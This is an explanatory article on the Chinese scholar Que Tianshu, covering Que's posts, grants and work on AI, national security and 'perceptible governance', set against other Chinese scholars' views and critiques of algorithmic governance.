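# Que Tianshu: career and research on governance, cyberspace, national security and artificial intelligence

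## Education, posts and research institutes

Que Tianshu (阙天舒) is a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law (ECUPL) in Shanghai who writes on governance, cyberspace, national security and artificial intelligence. Que's work on AI in public administration and state security covers what officials gain from using sensors and algorithms to inform their decisions, and the risks the state must then guard against. Que sometimes writes with Yan Shanshan (闫姗姗), a doctoral student at ECUPL.

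As of September 2025, Que was a professor at ECUPL's China Institute for Rule of Law Strategy (中国法治战略研究院) and a part-time researcher at Sichuan Police College's Key Laboratory of Smart Policing and National Security Risk Governance (智慧警务与国家安全风险治理重点实验室). The author note to *编织的智能* ("Woven Intelligence"), an article in the journal *Academic Monthly* (学术月刊), lists both posts (Que and Yan, 2025). The English names of the institute and laboratory are translations.

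The same article acknowledges a 2020 Ministry of Education project and a project that the Sichuan laboratory funded in 2023. A footnote cites a 2023 paper by Que and Yan on technology and national security governance in *Contemporary World and Socialism* (当代世界与社会主义), so the two had worked together for at least two years when the article appeared.

### What an author note can establish

Chinese academic journals print a short note with each article, in a form that varies little, giving the authors' posts, employers and postcodes, and usually the grants that funded the work. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, which argues against modelling the control of AI on that of nuclear technology, Su and Jia (2025) are listed as associate professors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Su has a second affiliation with a centre that evaluates innovation policy. In *全球数字治理赤字*, a study of failings in global digital governance,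 Cai and Li (2024) are listed as a professor and a master's student at Fudan University. Neither note mentions a degree or the year anyone took up a post.

Que's note has the same limits. It shows that Que was a professor by September 2025, but not when Que became one. Dating the promotion, or a move between departments, would require notes from a series of earlier articles, since a change of title between two issues would place the change of post between those dates.

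Education is the largest gap in the note, which gives no subject of study, university, year or supervisor. It also omits earlier jobs, administrative office, books and prizes. Que may still have books or prizes, since notes of this kind rarely have room for them. Only a curriculum vitae or a staff page could settle these points.

Que's present post is not a safe guide to Que's training, since a professor at an institute for rule-of-law strategy need not be a lawyer. Scholars who write on technology and government in China work in different kinds of department. Cai is at Fudan's Center for American Studies, while Chen, whose 2025 article *技术治理* ("Technological Governance") proposes a new paradigm for public management, is at a school of Marxism at Zhejiang University. *Academic Monthly* published Chen's article six months before Que and Yan's and gave both the library code D0, which stands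 for political theory in the Chinese classification. Although the code describes the article and not its authors, it places Que's recent work in political science rather than law or computing.

### ECUPL and the institute

ECUPL is one of China's older specialist law universities. Ren (2026) reports in *把法治写在祖国的大地上* that it held its first class in 1952, in a hall dating from 1929 on its Changning campus in Shanghai. According to Ren and Gao (2026) in *《华东政法大学法律专业学位教育三十年高质量发展白皮书》发布*, the State Council's degrees committee allowed eight institutions to pilot a professional master's degree in law in May 1995, including ECUPL, which was then still a college (华东政法学院).

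The characters 政法 in the university's name mean "political-legal". In China the term refers to a single sector of the state that includes the courts, the prosecutors, the police and the justice administration. ECUPL still trains people for that sector. In autumn 2026 it sent nearly 1,500 law undergraduates on a compulsory 13-week placement in almost 200 political-legal bodies across 30 cities (Ren and Gao 2026, *千余名学子奔赴法治一线*). AI is also among the subjects of the special classes in foreign-related law that the university set up for master's students in 2026 (Ren and Gao 2026).

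Que's institute is part of this university. Its name suggests that it researches how law serves national strategy, and 研究院 usually means a research body, while 学院 means a teaching school. Many institutes of this type in China write policy advice for officials. The author note does not indicate whether this one does, or for which officials, and the institute's title is not enough to conclude that Que has an advisory role.

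Yan is a student at ECUPL's School of Government (政府管理学院), while Que is a professor in another unit of the university. When a professor and a student publish together, as Que and Yan did in 2025, the professor is often the student's supervisor, and this may be true of Cai and Li at Fudan. Que and Yan's note does not list Que as Yan's supervisor or as holding any post in the School of Government.

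### The Sichuan laboratory and the grants

Sichuan Police College is in Luzhou, in south-west China, far from Shanghai, which is consistent with a part-time appointment. "Smart policing" (智慧警务) is the usual Chinese term for police work that relies on data, sensors and, increasingly, AI. The laboratory's name also includes "national security risk governance", which means finding threats to the state and dealing with them before they grow. The research the laboratory funds is the clearest sign, beyond its name, of what it does.

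One such project, number ZHKFZD2302, supported the 2025 article. The project's title translates roughly as "Changes in public opinion in the age of artificial intelligence: a review of risks and a study of governance". The laboratory funded it as a key project in its 2023 "open" programme, a type of programme that Chinese laboratories use to fund scholars from outside their own staff. The title's word for public opinion, 舆情, usually means public sentiment as officials monitor it, much of it online. By 2023, a police college was therefore funding research on how AI changes both what the public thinks and how the authorities track it, and Que received some of that funding as the project's leader or a participant.

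The other grant, 20JZD057, is a larger type of grant, and its subject is further from AI. It comes from the 2020 round of the Ministry of Education's major projects in philosophy and the social sciences, and concerns China's part in reforming and building the system of global governance. Chen's article draws on a project with a similar number, 22JZD028, about the public mood online during major risk events. Neither grant's title closely matches the article, since Que and Yan write about social governance within China and Chen sets out a general theory of public management.

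This loose fit is common because authors use the phrase "interim result" (阶段性成果) for anything that a member of a project's team produces along the way. The phrase does not identify the project's leader. Que's post at the Sichuan laboratory makes it plausible that Que led the project on public opinion. Que's role in the ministry's project is less clear, since the ministry's major awards normally support whole teams under a chief expert, and Que may have been one contributor among many.

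The two dates, 2020 for global governance and 2023 for AI, are not enough to show a change of direction, because projects overlap and run for years, and the 2025 article draws on both.

### The holistic national security concept

"National security" in the laboratory's name and the 2023 paper's title has a wider meaning than is usual in English. It comes from the holistic national security concept (总体国家安全观), the official doctrine that political, economic, military, technological and other kinds of security form one system. Xi Jinping, the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, proposed it on 15 April 2014 at the first meeting of the party's Central National Security Commission (China Daily, 2024). In Xi's formula, the people are the purpose of security, political security is its foundation and economic security is its cornerstone. The formula also includes military, cultural and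 social security.

Chinese law defines national security almost as broadly. In China Daily's summary, the National Security Law defines it as the absence of danger or threat, domestic or foreign, to sovereignty, unity, territory, the people's welfare, and sustainable economic and social development, together with the capacity to maintain that condition. On this reading, a false rumour that spreads online or a failure in the software that runs a city's services can be a matter of national security if its effects are serious enough. A laboratory that studies policing and national security together fits this definition, as does a police college's interest in how AI affects public opinion.

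The doctrine also partly explains why a law university works in this field. The Chinese government holds that security work should proceed under the rule of law and support economic development, which gives jurists and scholars of administration a role in a subject that elsewhere is left mostly to military and intelligence specialists. The doctrine also appears in funding. The state grant behind Cai and Li's article is for a project whose title describes research on digital sovereignty "from the perspective of" the holistic concept. Such a title is good evidence of the terms Chinese scholars use when they apply for money, but weaker evidence of what they would argue if they could choose their own terms.

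A definition this wide is open to the objection that it no longer separates security from ordinary government. Beijing says it opposes the overextension of security (安全泛化), which is in some tension with its own list. Que's work accepts the broad definition without questioning it. In 2025, Que and Yan's examples of security include monitoring financial transactions for fraud and the sensors in a private home, though they do not mention the doctrine by name.

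## From cyberspace governance to artificial intelligence and national security

The Chinese state had a doctrine for the internet before it had one for AI. In 2015, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Xi introduced the phrase "community of shared future in cyberspace" (网络空间命运共同体). Parete explains in *Community of Shared Future in Cyberspace*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of official terms, that the phrase stands for an order in which each state governs its own network under its own laws, and states set the rules of the internet among themselves without giving companies and civic groups an equal part. Parete reads the phrase as a way to legitimise government control of digital development.

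Data security followed, as Beijing launched its Global Data Security Initiative in 2020 and later negotiated frameworks with Arab and Central Asian states. In *China's Data Security Cooperation Initiatives and Their Implications*, Li Xirui (2022) sees these moves as a sign that China wants to set global standards, and expects them to intensify its rivalry with the United States.

Que's work touches the same subjects, from the 2020 project on global governance to the 2023 paper on technology and national security. The Sichuan laboratory's project on public opinion combines the older concern with the internet and the newer one with AI. Officials who monitor online sentiment now have to account for algorithms that choose what people see and software that can produce some of it. Que may have come to AI by this route, but that is an inference from titles and dates.

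Titles and dates also do not show how Que classifies the dangers of AI or which remedies Que prefers. The footnote in *Woven Intelligence* gives the 2023 paper's subject but not its argument. Other scholars have set out their positions on that subject in some detail, so the debate around it is easier to describe.

### Two meanings of securitization

In international relations, "securitization" usually means the process of coming to treat an issue as a matter of security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) apply the idea to the United States in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. They define the securitization of AI as talking about the technology as a security issue in a way that justifies exceptional political and regulatory treatment. Their evidence is 25 speech acts, or statements that are themselves political acts.

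Under this definition, an American official who calls AI a security issue is asking for it to be treated as exceptional, outside ordinary policy. In China, the holistic national security concept already counts technology as part of security, so an official who says the same there is asking for a smaller change. A scholar who writes about AI under that doctrine may simply be using the state's categories.

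Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, uses "securitization" (安全化) in a different sense. In *人工智能与国家安全* (2024), Li distinguishes it from the "sense of security" (安全感), which means understanding why and how AI bears on national security. Securitization, for Li, is the practical work of keeping the country secure in relation to AI, which means designing and controlling a process and building the capacity to carry it out. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells study how AI gets onto the security agenda, whereas Li assumes it is already there and asks what the state should do next.

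Events abroad gave Chinese scholars reasons to treat AI as a matter of national security. *A Reshaped World?*, a paper by scholars at Huaqiao University published after the launch of ChatGPT, links leadership in AI to the distribution of power between states. The leading country would gain in productivity, in its ability to set standards and in its control of information, which goes well beyond the safety of networks and data.

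Cai and Wang (2026), in *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power"), treat AI as a core variable in competition between great powers and trace how US strategy has changed under Donald Trump's second administration. They cite earlier research that found the strategy becoming more confrontational and less focused on governance. Any Chinese account of US strategy written in 2020 therefore describes a policy that has since changed.

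### Sorting risks by type

Writing on AI and security often lists what the technology can do for the state, then the kinds of harm it may cause, then the remedies. Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan follow this order in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理*, a study of AI and political security from China University of Mining and Technology. They write that AI helps officials identify what people need, simulate decisions before taking them and track the results as they come in, but that it can also carry risks into the political system once it is deeply embedded in public governance.

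Zhang and Xu sort these risks into three kinds. AI may increase conflicts between states over sovereignty in cyberspace, distance some users from mainstream ideology, and weaken the public's identification with the country's political institutions. They partly attribute these risks to what they call a failure of gatekeeping. In media studies, a gatekeeper is someone, such as an editor, who decides what reaches the public, and recommendation algorithms now do much of that selecting. Zhang and Xu propose that people check what the algorithms recommend, so that humans and machines share the gatekeeping. They also want better institutions and more use of AI to protect political security.

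The list is clear, but it depends on a broad idea of harm. A user who drifts away from official ideology counts as a risk even if everything they read was true. The remedy has the same problem, since a human reviewer told to protect political security may remove accurate criticism along with forgeries.

*人工智能发展的系统性风险治理* (2024) ("Governing the Systemic Risks of AI Development") raises a different objection. It accepts that sorting risks by type has helped scholars form concepts of AI risk, but argues that the types have no common measure (价值通约) because nobody has worked out an underlying concept of risk, a "meta-risk" (元风险), that they share. Without one, in its view, a government cannot deal with threats to public safety and threats to the state in a single scheme, or combine its efforts when internal and external dangers mix. The abstract criticizes the approach in general and names no scholar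 who follows it.

The article proposes replacing "risks by type" with "node risks" (节点风险). It starts from the holistic national security concept, which treats the different kinds of security as one system. If AI is closely connected to the rest of that system, a fault can spread, and how much it matters depends on those connections as well as on the function that failed. Governance should therefore attend to the points through which harm spreads and aim to keep the whole system resilient.

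### A forged video in a crisis

A hypothetical border crisis between two neighbouring states illustrates the difference. A forged video appears to show a general on one side ordering a retreat. It spreads within hours. Soldiers' families panic, some citizens stop believing official statements, and commanders on the other side wonder whether to advance.

Zhang and Xu's three kinds of risk all apply here to some extent. If the video came from abroad, it raises a question of sovereignty in cyberspace. It may also damage trust in political institutions and, less directly, attachment to the official ideology. The classification helps to decide which laws and agencies are concerned, but it gives no way to rank the harms. Because it was designed for political security, it also leaves out the most urgent harm, a military advance based on a false belief.

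An analysis by nodes would follow the video's path, which might run from the tool that made it to an account, a platform's recommendation system, a broadcaster and finally an officer who must decide whether to believe it. The idea is attractive because stopping the video at the recommendation system would reduce several harms at once. But the officer may be the more important node, because one mistaken decision could start a war even if few other people saw the video. Choosing between the two requires estimating how likely and how severe each harm would be. Identifying the nodes does not provide that estimate, so the problem of finding a common measure remains.

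Qi Haotian (2025), an associate professor at Peking University, proposes another classification in *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), sorting AI relations between countries by the level of risk and how easily it can be identified. Military uses, critical infrastructure and sensitive data generally involve high risk, while commercial and social services involve less. Technical problems tend to be easy to identify, while complex interactions and long-term indirect effects are hard. Qi derives four kinds of relation from these two properties: regulation and prevention, joint development, competitive confrontation and cautious isolation.

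On Qi's scale, the forged video is high-risk because of its military setting, but its identifiability differs between parts of the event. Detecting the forgery is largely a technical problem, but it is much harder to foresee how a frightened public and a rival army will react. A good detector would therefore solve only part of the problem, and it might do so too late.

Qi adds that countries perceive the same risk as more or less serious, so they differ in their willingness to cooperate and in the precautions they take, which makes friction more likely. Lists of domestic harms tend to miss this. In the border crisis, one government might regard the video as an attack while the other dismissed it as a prank. Contact between the two governments would then matter as much as any action by a platform.

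Governments have begun to arrange such contact on AI in general. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University reports in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026) that the Chinese and American presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold intergovernmental talks on AI. By then, the centre and the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, had held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue since October 2019. The collection also includes an essay by Dong Ting on possible cooperation against AI disinformation.

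### From why AI matters to how to secure it

All these schemes help to explain why AI is a security problem, and Li Yan considers that explanation the better-developed half of the subject. Li writes that practice in securing AI has made some progress, but research has not yet drawn enough from it, and frameworks that could guide officials are scarce. Like the criticism of sorting by type, this criticism is aimed at a field, and Li's abstract singles out no author.

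The border crisis suggests that such a framework would have to specify how to carry out its recommendations. "Strengthen human review" is a sound recommendation, but it requires a reviewer with authority to act, a time limit, a standard of proof and a procedure for restoring a genuine video removed by mistake. Even a good classification of risks does not supply these details.

Experience with earlier digital security may not fill the gap. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, compares AI security with network and data security in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). It finds that AI risks arise in more varied and complex settings, that testing is harder, that defences are still exploratory and that traditional management methods adapt poorly. The academy has some interest in this conclusion, since it proposes a new framework for industry in the same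 report. But Li also finds usable frameworks scarce, and the academy's comparison gives scholars who began with cyberspace governance a reason to treat AI as a separate subject.

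## Intelligent technology in government and society

Besides security, Que's work on AI deals with how digital technology affects government, an interest that goes back at least to *Government Management Innovation in the Age of Big Data* (2016), a short English paper for a Brazilian journal. In it, Que asked how officials could use the large amounts of data produced by websites, phones and sensors, and what citizens might lose.

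Que expected big data to make government more open and to let it tailor services to particular groups. Germany's labour agency, for example, had analysed its past records and adjusted its help for the unemployed, which cut spending and pleased users. The paper also lists forecasting public demands as a benefit but gives no argument for it, because the text under that heading repeats the paragraph on openness word for word.

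The dangers take up as much of the paper as the benefits. Que used "data dictatorship" to mean a heavy reliance on data that is less trustworthy than people imagine, in a society where a few organisations control most of it. Que also warned that prediction might lead to people being punished before committing any offence, and cited a United States project to identify possible terrorists from their personal characteristics and behaviour. As remedies, Que wanted organisations to be held accountable for how they use data, and civil society to balance the power of the state.

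### From mechanical calculation to human-machine fusion

In their 2025 article *Woven Intelligence*, Que and Yan return to these problems, now considering newer machines, and divide the history of sensing technology into three periods. In the first, "mechanical calculation" (机械计算), which lasted until the 1980s, large industrial sensors measured quantities such as temperature and pressure and sent the readings one way, for people or a separate system to process. From the 1980s, microelectronics made sensors smaller and connected them to processors and communication systems. Since about 2012, deep learning has let devices recognise what they record, predict what may follow and respond.

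Que and Yan call this last period "human-machine fusion" (人机融合), meaning that technology works together with human perception and judgement, not that it is implanted in people. For example, cameras and microphones help officials notice more across a city, and a large AI model interprets the recordings. However, the periods are defined by equipment, and an office with cameras from the 2020s can still make decisions as it did in the 1970s.

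Que and Yan trace officials' demand for intelligent systems to a fear of uncertainty. This fear produces a "managerialism" (管理主义) in which anything unpredictable is a fault to remove. Officials apply this thinking first to the environment and then to people, whose judgement comes to seem more error-prone than a rule or a program. They hand more decisions to the systems, and their own experience and feel for a situation count for less. This is the challenge to people's standing as the subjects of governance (人类主体性), meaning those who govern and act and are not merely managed by a system.

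Que and Yan also argue that online contact weakens personal ties and trust, that standardised systems suit some neighbourhoods poorly, and that people absorbed in their own digital worlds lose interest in public affairs. They support these claims mostly with other scholars' general arguments, so it is hard to judge how large the effects are or how much government technology contributes to them.

### Perceptible governance and its three supports

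Que and Yan's proposed answer is "perceptible governance" (可感知治理), translated as "Perceptual Governance" in the article's English abstract. They define it as digital governance that continuously senses individuals and society and combines the data with human understanding, so that the whole system can adjust itself. Officials perceive what is happening, and residents should in turn be able to perceive the results in the services they use.

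The first support is a way of producing knowledge from what Que and Yan call "holographic space" (全息空间), which combines physical and virtual, public and private spaces. Digital models of the city track its buildings, connected devices measure people's movements, and social networks provide data on their opinions and feelings. Software then looks for relations in the combined data. Hangzhou's City Brain, a system that manages the city's traffic, analyses a graph of 250 million linked points to work out how congestion spreads. Officials can also test a policy or rehearse an emergency on a "digital twin", a working virtual copy of a real setting, such as the one built for the Beijing Winter Olympics.

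The second support is the motive for using this knowledge, which is to meet personal and social needs together. Sensors and software that infers emotions are meant to reveal needs. Officials would then compare traffic, spending and online opinion to find likely conflicts, act on them, and monitor the response. Que and Yan report that Hangzhou's City Brain adjusts the signals at 1,300 junctions and has cut ambulances' travel time by 50%. They describe this as an optimal balance between individual travel and public rescue, and say that algorithms can replace either-or choices by finding a "Pareto optimum".

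A situation is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A single problem usually has many such solutions, so calling one Pareto optimal doesn't show that it is the best. One signal plan might save an ambulance four minutes and delay other drivers by one minute each, while another saves the ambulance two minutes and barely delays them. Both can be Pareto optimal. An algorithm can discard wasteful plans, but somebody still has to decide how much delay to other drivers a faster ambulance is worth.

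Que and Yan's other example of balance is the health codes on phones that controlled movement in China during the pandemic. They credit the changing rules for red and yellow codes with protecting basic travel while restricting people at risk. But officials could also misuse this flexibility. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from protesting over frozen savings.

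The third support is self-adapting coordination among government, companies, citizens and technology. To control pollution, for instance, an algorithm would combine monitor readings with companies' discharge logs and residents' health reports, and a surge of complaints would raise a problem's priority. In a typhoon, the same parties would form a temporary network, with officials directing resources, companies moving supplies and residents sharing information. Que and Yan liken this to an immune system, which keeps its core functions stable and rearranges the rest.

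The comparison explains flexibility well but does not address authority, since a city government, unlike an immune system, normally needs permission to change its response. Civil society, which Que had counted on in 2016 to check the state, is also not one of the four parties. Citizens take part as individuals, mainly by supplying data and giving feedback.

Que and Yan's argument is conceptual. They collected no data, interviewed nobody and compared no cities. They give no source for the Hangzhou figures, so a reader cannot tell which ambulances or years the 50% figure covers, or whether anything else changed at the same time. Even if that figure is right, it is much stronger evidence that software can speed up ambulances than that a city can balance personal and social needs in general.

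### Can technology be both an equal and an assistant?

Que and Yan take their account of technology from actor-network theory, which the sociologists Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed in the 1980s. In this theory, an actor is anything that affects what others do. Latour's well-known example is the speed bump, which slows drivers much as a police officer would. Researchers using the theory are meant to describe people and things in the same terms and find out, case by case, which of them shaped the outcome.

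In the theory, networks form through "translation" (转译), and Que and Yan apply its four steps to government. First, somebody defines a problem in a way that makes technology part of the solution. Here the problem is a society too complex for the old methods. The other parties then gain an interest in the solution: officials want better decisions, companies want sales and residents want shorter journeys. Next they accept roles in the network, and finally they act together.

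Que and Yan describe the role of technology in ways that are hard to reconcile. They call it a key actor as important as people, but add that it mostly serves as a foundation and coordinator among human actors. They also describe people and technology as equals that shape each other, then write a page later that technology is not fully people's equal and that both technological development and social governance must put people at the centre.

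Part of this is consistent. Actor-network theory treats people and things alike to explain events, which does not commit anyone to giving them the same moral worth. A bridge may matter as much to a town's trade as its merchants do, but that does not give it the same rights. Technology can likewise be as important a cause as people are, while only people's interests count as ends.

The claim that technology mostly coordinates is harder to defend because it is empirical. Que and Yan write that technical systems are gradually taking the lead in the flow of information and in decisions, and that algorithms set priorities in allocating resources. A program that decides whose request an office handles first does more than connect the two sides. Latour distinguished intermediaries, which pass things on unchanged, from mediators, which alter what passes through them, and such a program is clearly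 a mediator. Under the theory, a researcher also cannot assign technology the lesser role before examining a particular network.

The supporting role makes more sense as an aim. Que and Yan fault actor-network theory for hiding unequal power and making marginal voices harder to hear, and they want technology to serve human welfare. Their image of weaving (编织) fits this reading, since technology draws people together in a new pattern for purposes that people should set. They expect technology companies to gain power and governments to lose some of their own judgement. In response, they offer principles, such as humane care and a balance of interests, more than institutions that could enforce the aim.

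### A fall in a neighbourhood flat

Que and Yan mention home sensors only briefly, as a way to keep a household safe. A hypothetical example, which is not from their article, makes the model more concrete. A neighbourhood office installs motion sensors in the flats of 1,000 older residents who live alone. When a sensor registers what looks like a fall, the software alerts a neighbourhood worker, who telephones and then visits.

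All three supports are present: data from a private room becomes public knowledge, the service meets a personal and a social need, and the office adjusts the software as results come in. The sensor is also an actor in the theory's sense, because without it nobody would have come, but the worker still decides whether to force the door.

Que and Yan recognise that tracking people's movements and health leaves them exposed and less secure. They cite Jiangsu province's data regulation, which encourages research into removing identifying details and limits the collection of personal information to the minimum needed for its purpose. That limit is hard to reconcile with their first support, which depends on mining both private and public data in depth. For the flats, the minimum might be a signal that somebody has fallen, but a system built to sense a resident's whole situation would also need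 data on sleep, visitors and mood. Que and Yan do not say which should take priority, and they list the close protection of personal data among the individual concerns that draw people away from public life.

Que and Yan give refusal only a single phrase, saying that rules such as Jiangsu's protect a "right to object" (异议权), without explaining how a person would use it. A resident who wants the sensor removed would need to know whom to ask, and whether the office would keep visiting. Zhang Qingbo, a law professor, is more specific in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* (2025), a study of the legal risks of digital regulation, which proposes a right to refuse decisions made by algorithm. It also calls for automated systems to tell people their procedural rights and to include points at which an official hears them. These measures would help a resident whom the software had removed from the visiting list.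 They would not by themselves get the sensor removed, but Zhang Qingbo also holds that the state's collection of information must be proportionate to its purpose.

The largest gap is that Que and Yan give no procedure for correcting mistakes, though they name algorithmic bias as a problem for regulators and say that machine perception needs to become more accurate and stable. Suppose that one of the 1,000 residents falls each day, and that the sensors catch nine falls in ten but raise a false alarm in 1% of flats daily. The office would receive about eleven alerts a day, of which roughly one would be real, and workers might soon stop hurrying to respond. Making the software less sensitive would reduce wasted visits but miss more falls, and a missed fall may leave no record that could be used to improve the system.

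Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. A month after Que and Yan's article, *Academic Monthly* published Gu and Guo's (2025) study of algorithmic bias, *算法偏误的公共治理*. Gu and Guo point out that algorithms can under-represent particular groups and misidentify their members more often. They attribute this partly to user feedback, which is supposed to improve a self-adjusting system. A sensor trained on people who walk unaided might misidentify a resident in a wheelchair. Que and Yan expect perceptible governance to pay more attention to older and disabled people, but that depends on the equipment identifying them correctly.

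### The paradoxes of algorithmic governance

More accurate sensors would reduce some of these errors. In *Paradoxes and Paradigm Shifts in the Logical Presuppositions of Algorithmic Governance* (2026), Zhang Haizhu and Li Zhixin of Northeastern University in Shenyang doubt that better technology can remove the deeper problem. They attribute it to what governments assume when they use algorithms: that data represents society faithfully, that the past will repeat itself and that the tools are neutral. They do not discuss Que and Yan's model, but it relies on some of the same assumptions.

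Their first paradox concerns uncertainty. Governments adopt algorithms for certainty, but data leaves out whatever nobody can digitise, models simplify, and a correlation gives only a probability for any one person. "Big data" is therefore not all the data. Que wrote in 2016 that with big data the sample equals the population, and the 2025 article still expresses hope for a view of every detail. Zhang and Li would keep sample surveys, causal theories and accounts rich in local context. In the flats, a worker who asks residents why they fall may learn of a loose stair carpet that no sensor detects.

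The second paradox is that public values conflict. Training a better algorithm takes more data, which reduces privacy, and publishing how the algorithm works may help people to game it. Que and Yan also see the conflict between personal and social needs, but they trust continuous adjustment to resolve it.

Zhang and Li's third paradox, the self-fulfilling prediction, is directly relevant to that trust. If software wrongly marks a district as high in crime, police send more patrols there, make more arrests, and enter those arrests into the software as evidence that its prediction was right. A self-adjusting system can therefore assign more confidence to its predictions without becoming more accurate. "Paradox" may be too strong a word, since police could check the prediction against victim surveys, which do not depend on where officers patrol. But someone has to collect that evidence separately,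 because the feedback loop does not produce it.

The last paradox is depoliticisation. An algorithm that looks neutral still distributes benefits and burdens, and its apparent neutrality helps its designers escape blame. Que and Yan agree that the use of technology involves political and value choices, but they differ from Zhang and Li over resistance. In the 2025 article, they treat people's distrust of intrusive systems as partly an obstacle to the healthy development of the network. Zhang and Li regard users who hide their data or leave a platform as a source of pressure for reform, and want the people whom an algorithm affects to debate where and how the government may use it.

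Zhang and Li offer no more field evidence than Que and Yan do, and they state that their paper is not a study of practice. They also leave open how ordinary people would learn to take part, particularly those who do not know that an algorithm is affecting them. A residents' meeting could decide whether the sensors in the flats record images or send only an alarm, but the residents most likely to fall may be the least able to attend.
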